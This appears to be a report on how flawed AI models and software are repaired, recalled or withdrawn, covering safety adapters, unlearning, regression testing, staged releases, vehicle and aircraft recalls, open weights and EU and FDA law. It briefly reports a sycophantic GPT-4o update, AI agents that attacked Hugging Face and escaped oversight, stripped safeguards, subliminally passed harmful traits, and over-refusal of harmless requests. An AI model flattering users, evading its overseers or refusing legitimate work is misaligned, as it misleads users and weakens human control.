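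The main test covered 14 models, 9 based on Llama-3.2-1B and 5 on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Two were the original instruction-following versions, so the averages for repaired models cover the other 12. The researchers used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts and grouped the results into four scores from 0 to 100. Higher scores are better, and a high score on harmless requests means that the model seldom refuses them.

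| Score | Llama original | Llama derivatives | With adapter | Qwen original | Qwen derivatives | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting general misuse | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Resisting cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
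| Average | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

The adapter recovered about 55% of the average loss on Llama and 36% on Qwen. Those percentages overstate how much of the original models' behavior it restored. The Qwen derivatives' biggest problem was refusing far more harmless requests than the original did, and the adapter made this slightly worse. Their average rose mainly because they became better than the original at resisting misuse. The Llama derivatives had lost more than half of their score for knowledge and reasoning, and the adapter recovered none of it.

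The averages also hide failures. Three of the eight Llama derivatives had a lower average score with the adapter than without it. In a smaller test on larger models, Llama-3.1-8B derivatives gained only 0.6 points on average. Derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 0.4 points on average, refusing more harmless requests and doing worse on knowledge and reasoning. The choice of harmless prompts may be part of the problem. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary instructions and tried again on two of the derivatives with side effects, both scored better overall than without an adapter.

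Differences this small are hard to measure. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. For some groups of models, relying on a single judge would have shown a loss in safety instead of a gain. The prompts used to find the safety direction came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so the adapter might do worse on other requests.

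Han and Takahashi do not claim that the repair is robust to adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps adjusting a prompt to get past the repaired model, or to attackers who have the weights. They plan to review the adapters before releasing them because someone could use the same technique to weaken a model. They advise organisations to test each derivative with and without the adapter before deciding whether to use it, and to treat an untested adapter as a stopgap at most. One file can save most of the engineering work for hundreds of derivatives, but each derivative still needs its own tests. The adapter would not fix the dosage error, which is unrelated to refusing harmful requests.

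### Further training and its side effects

If the small model on the bedside tablets cannot tell the two units apart, the developer will probably have to train it further on letters with correct doses and then distribute a complete new model. The software firm has to repeat any tuning it did on the old hosted version, and the volunteer has to compress the new small version again. If the repair goes wrong, anyone who kept the old file can go back to it.

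Training a model for one purpose often harms it in other ways. The eight Llama derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested had lost an average of 9.5 points on knowledge and reasoning. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic combined several changes that OpenAI had found beneficial individually, but OpenAI concluded that together they may have tipped the model towards flattery. A developer that corrects five flaws separately should therefore test the final model with all five corrections.

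### When only retraining will do

None of these repairs reliably removes what a model learned from particular data. An image generator trained on the illegal images in LAION-5B still carries their influence in its weights, even if a filter blocks every attempt to produce something similar. Unlearning is a group of methods meant to remove such influence from a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

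Reuel and colleagues list several unsolved problems with unlearning. A narrow method may leave related material behind, and a broad one may remove harmless knowledge. It is unclear whether unlearning something in English also removes it in other languages. A model that no longer repeats a passage word for word may still paraphrase it. They also cite work from 2022 in which protecting some memorised examples exposed others that were previously safe.

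The image generators are particularly hard to test. To find out whether unlearning had worked, staff would have to try to produce child sexual abuse images, which is a crime in many countries. They could be much more confident in a model trained from scratch on a cleaned dataset, although they would still depend on how well the dataset had been cleaned.

Filtering data before training also seems to protect a model for longer than adding safeguards later. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained language models from scratch without documents about dangerous biology. These models resisted attempts to teach them that material for much longer than models with safeguards added after training, though they could still use the information when someone put it in a prompt. Durability matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot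 make other people keep a filter or prefix in place.

It can be hard to tell whether data written by another model is clean. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they removed everything except the numbers, a second model trained on the lists also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

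Developers often use one model to write training data for the next, which could undermine a recall. If the flawed model wrote some of its replacement's training data, the replacement might end up with the same flaw even if staff read every line and found nothing wrong. The developer should discard data that the flawed model wrote, or at least not use it to train models from the same family. The developer's inventory should also record which model wrote which data.

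Retraining is the right choice when the developer has to remove all influence of some data, when smaller repairs keep failing, or when the developer cannot rely on operators to keep a protection in place. Because retraining takes months, it is a poor choice for an urgent flaw unless something else limits the harm in the meantime. For the dosage error, a filter and checks by pharmacists could limit the harm.

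### Regression testing

Even a successful repair can break products that depended on the old behaviour. Suppose the software firm noticed some of the wrong doses months ago and added a rule that divides any implausibly large dose by 1,000. The developer then repairs the model so that it writes doses correctly. The rule now makes an unusually large but correct dose a thousand times too small. A change of format can do similar damage, for example if the program looks for "micrograms" and the repaired model writes "mcg".

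Regression testing means running the same tests before and after a change to find what has stopped working. Such tests can miss a problem, as happened with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the assistant's instructions on 16 April 2026 to make its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. After users complained, staff removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the new line had lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic removed it on 20 April. The line had also affected two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the company now wants to restrict such changes to the model they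 are meant for.

That line was the last of three changes that had made the assistant worse since March. The first reduced how much the models reasoned by default, and the second had a bug that discarded their earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that many Anthropic employees were not using the public version of the program, which helped to hide the problems. A user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of the assistant's session files and found that it had begun to do less research before editing code. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms largely match. Deployers' records can evidently reveal problems that a developer's tests miss.

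Small declines are also hard to detect. Suppose a product passes 80% of its tests before a repair and 77% afterwards. With 200 tests of each version, the difference would be smaller than its standard error of about 4 points. Making the difference twice the standard error would take about 1,500 tests of each version. Running the same cases on both versions and comparing the results case by case usually requires fewer tests.

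Before the dosage repair goes out, the developer and the software firm should check at least the following:

- the letters that originally produced wrong doses, along with reworded versions and other languages
- doses that were correct before, including unusually large and small ones
- harmless requests that the repaired model might now refuse
- general abilities, such as summarising a patient's history
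- the complete letter program, with its own instructions, rules and filters
- each compressed or further-trained version that will receive the repair

The firm has to run some of these tests itself because the developer does not have the firm's program or letters. A developer with thousands of customers could give all of them early access to the repaired model and ask those with high-risk products to report their results. People should also read some of the letters. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts, and has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the measured results are favourable.

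### Staged release

A developer can limit the damage from a bad repair by giving it to a small group first and waiting before releasing it more widely. Engineers call this wait a soak period. Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual releases for changes that might make Claude Code less capable, and OpenAI said it might let volunteers try some updates early.

A staged release leaves everyone outside the first group with the flaw for longer. Suppose a flaw causes 10 harms a day, and the developer can repair every system now, or repair 10% of them today and the rest tomorrow. If the repair works, the staged release allows 9 harms that an immediate one would prevent. But the repair might have its own defect, which would cause 100 harms a day if installed on every system and take staff a day to notice and reverse. An immediate release would then cause 100 harms, while a staged one would cause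 19, with 10 from the new defect and 9 from the old flaw. Staging therefore causes fewer harms on average if the chance of a bad repair is above 10%.

If the original flaw causes 50 harms a day, waiting allows 45 more harms when the repair works, and staging is better only if the chance of a bad repair is above 50%. The more harm a flaw is doing, the less time the developer should spend on stages. Suspending the flawed feature during the release leaves more time for them, because the wait then does much less harm.

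The first group has to be large enough to reveal a problem. If only 1% of systems receive the bad repair, it causes about one harm on the first day, which staff could easily miss. Hospitals where pharmacists check every letter would make a good first group for the dosage repair, because the pharmacists would catch most new errors and could report them within hours. Staff also have to measure the right thing. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update did not reveal the flattery, and the company then released the update in about a day to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users.

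Some deployers will ask to keep the old version until they have tested their products with the new one. The developer could allow this for a week or two if those deployers block doses or check them by hand, and then switch the old version off. It can set such a deadline only for a model on its own servers. Operators who have downloaded the weights decide whether and when to install the repair.

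## Withdrawing copies the developer does not control

When a flawed system runs on machines that other people own, the developer has to get a repair or an off switch onto each one. This is easiest with devices that accept updates over the internet, slower with devices that an engineer has to visit, and hardest with model weights that anyone may have copied.

### Tesla's recall of two million cars

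In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States to change the software behind Autosteer, a feature that helps with steering while the driver keeps watch. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as warnings and checks that might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing the feature. The regulator NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021 and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but accepted a recall to settle the matter.

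The update made the warnings more prominent and the checks on drivers' attention stricter. It also suspended Autosteer for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Drivers could also be confused about what the car was doing, because nudging the steering wheel could cancel the automatic steering but leave cruise control on. The car then kept its speed with nobody steering. Tesla added an option that cancels both together, so the car slows noticeably.

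Tesla began sending the update on 12 December. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* explains that cars with a cabin camera and newer hardware came first. The company planned to post letters to owners two months later. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90% of the cars had the remedy by the end of March 2024 and almost 98% by the end of September. Tesla repaired only about 14,000 more in all of 2025, which left 23,728. It reported none of the two million cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe, so some of the remaining cars are probably no longer on the road.

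It is much less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost grip; and in five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automated steering. In the agency's tests with the cabin camera covered, staff could find no difference in when the warnings began. The option meant to prevent the steering confusion was off by default in cars already on the road, so a car could count as repaired without using it. Drivers who turned it on could also switch it off again, even while driving.

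Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying Tesla tried to get away with the smallest possible remedy. The 20 crashes don't prove him right, because the update may have prevented others. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow a proper comparison. It does not appear to have published a conclusion.

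### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had an easier job because it owns its cars. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 of them because they could drive past stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Neither the new prediction software nor the existing feature was obviously wrong by itself, so a regression test would have had to cover them together to catch the fault.

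The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after the repair was finished, its safety board decided to issue a recall. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, whereas Tesla still had about 209,000 cars to update after three and a half months. Waymo's fleet is far smaller, but Waymo also didn't have to notify owners or wait for them to install the update.

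Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed and reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that by January the district's bus cameras had recorded at least 22 incidents that school year, the latest on 19 December.

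An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's mistake. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Better driving software would not have corrected the worker's mistake, although software that reliably recognised the signals would not have needed the worker's answer. The remote workers are part of the system, so Waymo should include them when it tests a repair.

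Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that federal investigators added another Austin case, from 25 March, to their inquiry. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of Waymo's cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that most of the incidents happened after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but citations cover only violations that someone recorded and pursued. To calculate a failure rate, investigators would also need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus.

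Waymo handled two later faults by restricting the cars before it had a full repair. In the first, some cars could slow for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had these interim changes by 20 April 2026. NHTSA (2026) lists the final remedy as still in development. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. It again restricted operations first. It then updated the software on all its driverless vehicles between 16 and 29 June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

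The manufacturer of the bedside tablets could follow the same order by switching off dose suggestions on every connected tablet on the first day and sending the repaired model later. It should count installations separately from dose errors that continue afterward. Tesla and Waymo installed their updates on nearly every car, but the regulator still had reason to investigate whether the updates worked.

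### Airbus aircraft that needed a visit

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost altitude and diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the computers that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. On 28 November it told airlines to fix about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, more than half of those in service, and Europe's aviation regulator made the fix compulsory.

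Most of the aircraft needed a rollback, in which an engineer went to the aircraft and loaded the previous version of the software. This took two or three hours. Early estimates were that 900 to 1,000 older aircraft would need a new computer, which takes longer and depends on the supply of parts. An aircraft could not carry passengers until it was fixed, but the European regulator allowed up to three flights without passengers so that airlines could move aircraft to a place with engineers and equipment.

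By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed correcting. The airlines had corrected about 98% of them in a few days by sending people to each one, while Tesla took more than nine months to reach that share over the internet. Airlines knew where every aircraft was, had engineers on duty, and lost money for every hour an aircraft stood idle, whereas a Tesla owner who delayed the update could keep driving.

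Acting this quickly caused disruption. The Colombian airline Avianca said the action affected 70% of its fleet, and it stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December. Passengers whose flights are cancelled can usually wait a day or take another flight, but a hospital may have no alternative to an AI system. A ban on using the system until someone repairs it would therefore need an exception for patients who depend on it.

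The rural clinics in the dosage example have none of the airlines' advantages. The charity may have one technician and no list of which laptops hold the model. It could at least apply a simple version of the aviation rule, under which staff don't use the program for doses until the technician has visited but may still use it for other letters.

### WizardLM-2 and its copies

On 15 April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models. The team removed them about a day later, saying it had accidentally skipped a test for toxic output that Microsoft required before release. By then other people had downloaded the models. They posted copies and compressed versions on Hugging Face, and companies began selling access to the largest model on their own servers.

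Microsoft had little room to object because the team had released the models under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that gives everyone an irrevocable right to copy, change and share the work. Microsoft had shown only that the team had not tested the models, not that they were dangerous, so many users saw no reason to delete their copies. The case shows that a model can spread too widely to be recalled after a single day online, but it is poor evidence of how people would respond to a warning of serious harm.

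In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image-generation models, banned models built to imitate real people. People often used these models to make sexual images without consent. In July 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find on Civitai, but the people who most wanted them had time to save copies.

In the autumn of 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had produced a false allegation of sexual assault against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from the public. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, and downloaded copies were unaffected. The removal still reduced the risk that a casual user would believe a false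 answer.

### What repositories, hosts, licences and new releases can do

The developer of an open-weight model can still take several measures, or ask others to take them.

| Measure | What it can achieve | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A repository removes the model | Ends new downloads from that page, and stops programs that fetch the model each time they start | Delete saved copies, or reliably find renamed ones |
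| A cloud company stops offering it | Ends access for every customer who used the company's copy | Reach machines elsewhere |
| The licence restricts its use | Gives companies a legal reason to stop, and the developer grounds to sue | Stop people who ignore it or whom nobody can identify |
| The developer releases a corrected version | Gives willing users something to switch to | Make anyone switch, or correct existing derivatives |

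A repository can also help deliver warnings. Hugging Face lets publishers require an account and contact details before a download. A developer that used this option could write to everyone who had downloaded the model from the site, though not to people who got it from someone else. After the repository removes the files, it can leave a warning on the page so that a clinic whose download failed can find out why.

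Cloud companies can also act against customers who install a flawed model themselves, if their terms allow it. But they would have to know what each customer is running, and many customers pay for privacy.

Some licences contain stronger terms on updates and misuse than Apache 2.0. The licence for the first Stable Diffusion models calls for users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, and reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely. A hospital's lawyers would probably take the first clause seriously, but the second has little practical effect because the developer cannot reach a file of weights on a disconnected computer.

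A corrected release may not stay corrected. Han and Takahashi developed a removable adapter that strengthens safeguards in derivative models, but they note that other researchers have used the same kind of technique to remove safeguards. In one study they cite, researchers needed only the weights to alter Alibaba's Qwen chat models so that they complied with up to about 80% of harmful test requests.

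### How quickly users move to a corrected version

There seem to be no good measurements of how fast users of open-weight models replace a flawed version. The available cases suggest that the speed depends on whether users want the correction. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Many users complained that the new model was worse, and some stayed with version 1.5, which Runway left on Hugging Face until August 2024. Stability AI loosened the filter in its next release, a few weeks after 2.0.

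Some users of ordinary software are slow to update even when they gain nothing from the flaw. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java component, received enormous publicity. Yet in 2024 Sonatype, which maintains the main public repository for Java software, found that about 13% of downloads of the component were still vulnerable versions. Programs that nobody had edited since before the repair probably made many of those downloads automatically.

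A small group of operators who never switch can cause most of the remaining harm. Suppose 10,000 operators run the flawed small model and together cause 10 harms a day. If 90% of them switch at a steady pace over 30 days, that 90% will cause about 135 harms before they have all switched. If the other 10% never switch, they will cause one harm a day, or 365 in a year. After the first month, the developer would do better to look for the operators who have not switched than to make the download faster.

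### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights can point to the sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An open-weight model running on a hospital's own computers would have kept working. The hospital could also have kept the same version for years, tested each update before installing it, and continued to use the model if the developer went bankrupt. If the hospital were outside the United States, the U.S. government could not switch off a model its doctors rely on.

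Having the weights also makes some repairs easier. The hospital or an outside expert can examine the model and load a removable adapter without waiting for the developer. Users of a hosted model have to wait. Operators also have good reason to cooperate when a flaw harms their own patients. The charity doesn't want its laptops to give wrong doses, so the main difficulty is telling it about the flaw.

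Supporters add that keeping one model private achieves little if a similar one is already public. The US Commerce Department took roughly this position in July 2024, when it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep monitoring their risks.

One argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer knows little about the model's dangers on the day of release. O'Brien and colleagues argue that tests before release will miss some dangers and that a model can become more capable afterwards without any change to its weights. People may find better prompts, connect it to new tools or build it into an agent that plans its own work. These improvements can arrive quickly compared with the months needed to train a new base model. A model could therefore be safe to publish and, a year later, help people make weapons. The developer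 could restrict a hosted model the same day it found this out, but if the weights were public, the people it most needed to stop would be the least likely to delete their copies.

The argument about similar models is also weaker at the frontier, because the first developer to publish a given capability has no equivalent model to point to. If each developer after that cites the one before it, a single careless release could be used to justify all the later ones.

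Much of the disagreement arises because people have different flaws in mind. For mistakes that operators want to correct, such as the dosage error, open weights have real advantages and the lack of a recall is often tolerable. But nothing in the table above is adequate for dangerous abilities that some operators want to keep, and the decision to publish the weights is then close to final. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues advise developers of the most capable models to keep control of access. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would help only with dangers the developer anticipated.

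Hospitals could get much of what they want from open weights without a public release. A developer could license a private copy to each hospital under a contract that requires repairs or deletion by a set date and forbids the developer from ending the licence without notice except in an emergency. The developer would then know who had the model and whom to call. This arrangement would suit a large hospital better than a charity with no lawyer. Each additional copy also increases the risk of theft, so O'Brien and colleagues advise care even with partners who hold the weights.

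## Legal orders and case-by-case approvals

If a company refuses to repair or withdraw a flawed system, someone else needs the power to make it act. Regulators can delay a company that wants to act, because some repairs need a new assessment before they can be used. European and American law both create these problems, in different ways.

### Who can order a recall in the EU

The EU AI Act makes the provider responsible first. Article 20 covers high-risk systems, mainly those used in sensitive fields such as hiring, policing and public benefits, or as safety components in products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to believe that such a system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the system endangers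 health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

The duty to take these steps applies without an order. If the hospital letter program were a high-risk system, the duty would fall on the software firm that sells it, not on the developer of the model inside it.

National authorities can step in if a company doesn't act. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure:

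1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk evaluates it against the Act's requirements.
2. If it finds a breach, it requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of at most 15 working days.
3. If the company does too little, the authority itself restricts, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
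4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For practices the Act bans outright, the period is 30 days.

The company must correct every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU, so an order from France can lead to repairs in Poland. But each case concerns a particular AI system. An authority that found the dosage error in the letter program would have to evaluate the bedside tablets separately, even if both used the same model.

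*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". For that evaluation, *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Before making a request, the Commission can also negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with a request.

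Article 93 suits shared flaws best because one request can cover a component used in hundreds of products. But the request goes to the provider, who cannot retrieve an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it. The Act also defines "recall" only for AI systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model would require of the companies whose products contain it.

A single flaw can also involve several regulators. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, systems that developers build on their own models, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. If the model with the dosage error also ran its developer's chatbot, the AI Office would handle the chatbot and a national authority would handle the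 letter program.

### Which powers apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 20.

| Provision | Who acts | What it covers | Applies from |
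|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | The provider, without waiting for an order | High-risk systems that break the Act | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Article 79 | National authorities | AI systems that present a risk and break the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | The Commission | General-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |

Article 79 currently gives authorities limited power to order recalls. It has been in force since August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but an authority must find a breach before ordering a recall under it, and the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Authorities can still act on rules already in force, such as the ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide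 turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The dosage error breaks no such rule. The European Commission's *Article 82* lets authorities demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. They probably can't use that power yet either, since the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Until those rules apply, an authority worried about wrong doses would have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's rules for medical devices if the product counts as one.

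### No recall order so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an order to withdraw or recall a model. Its AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers in late August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra obligations.

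On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a journalist asked the European Commission what it could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many such incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies, though possibly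 not until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). No national recall order under Article 79 seems to be public.

The Commission's caution is understandable, since a recall would disrupt every product built on the model, and a company could challenge a poorly supported order in court. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The signatories of an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urge the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.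 They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims itself. That seems the more urgent demand, because a regulator that relies on a developer's own account will struggle to justify a recall the developer opposes.

The US government's export-control order on Claude Fable 5 came much faster, but with little explanation.

### One repair, many assessments

When a provider makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Retraining one model could therefore require a separate assessment of every high-risk product that contains it. Providers assess most systems in the sensitive fields themselves, but many medical devices need an assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body, which may have a queue.

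Suppose 40 products contain a retrained model. Each review takes three weeks, and the reviewers can handle five products at a time, so they approve the last product after 24 weeks, and the average wait is 13.5 weeks. If each product causes one harm every ten days while it waits, the 40 products cause about 378 harms before the reviewers finish.

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider may also have too little time to get a repaired system assessed. An authority can give the provider 15 working days to correct a system, but a new assessment may take months. The provider would then have to disable the system first and repair it later, which is reasonable only if users have a safe fallback.

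It can be hard to decide whether a repair counts as a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake in the program's menus clearly doesn't count, but retraining the model might, even if the aim is only to make the product work as its provider always claimed.

The Act as passed in 2024 also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A thorough repair could therefore bring an old product under the full rules, and a provider might choose a weaker repair to avoid that.

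### Approving changes in advance

A medical device manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For the route that most AI devices take, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. The FDA can also approve some changes before they are needed.

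FDA guidance from 2017 advises that a software change is unlikely to need a new submission if it only returns a device to its cleared specification. A manufacturer could probably use this exception to correct a line of code that mislabels units. Retraining a model to fix a flaw is less likely to qualify, because the retrained model may also behave differently in cases unrelated to the flaw.

A predetermined change control plan can cover retraining. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. It has to include:

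- a description of each planned change, such as retraining on scans from additional hospitals
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, including the results that version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission, provided it follows the protocol and the new version passes the tests. The plan covers only the changes it describes, and it does not cover any change that gives the device a new intended use. The manufacturer generally has to ask the FDA before loosening the tests.

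Suppose the FDA regulated the bedside tablets and had approved a plan to retrain their model whenever it misread too many doses. The plan might require the new version to make fewer errors than the old one on 20,000 test letters, including 2,000 for children. The manufacturer could then repair the dosage error as soon as a retrained model passed. The plan would be least useful if the developer withdrew the model altogether, which is the kind of recall that disrupts the most products, because the manufacturer would need a model from another company and the plan would probably not cover it.

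Few devices have such a plan. The FDA had authorised about 950 AI devices by November 2024, before it published the final guidance, and a manufacturer must make a new submission to add a plan to an older device. The number of plans should grow as manufacturers replace those devices, although writing a plan takes extra work and helps only if the manufacturer ends up needing the planned change.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

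In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues linked 60 of those 950 devices, about 6%, to 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

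These results suggest that the FDA's review before sale misses problems that appear soon after doctors start using a device. Most AI devices take a route that usually does not require a trial on patients, since the manufacturer only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the FDA reviews a repaired device by the same route, it could miss similar problems.

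The study does not show how dangerous AI devices are. Some recalls may have had causes unrelated to the AI, such as faults in the surrounding software. A widely used device is also more likely to be recalled than a rarely used one with the same flaw, because more people can notice it. Patient trials before sale would probably catch some of these faults, but requiring a new trial for every repair would leave faulty devices in use for longer.

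### The US federal stop-use rule

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks certain safeguards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The rule does not cover national security systems.

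Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. They have to test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system, but must explain in writing why meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must review each waiver every year, report it to the budget office and publish a summary. A veterans' hospital might qualify for a waiver if its doctors could not safely write every letter by hand. Small pilot projects can also be exempt for a limited time.

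The memorandum replaced a 2024 version that had a similar deadline and let agencies request extensions of up to a year. By December 2024, agencies had received extensions for about nine in ten of the systems they had identified as affecting rights or safety. Some agencies may have needed the time, but a deadline with so many extensions does little to protect people from a flawed system.

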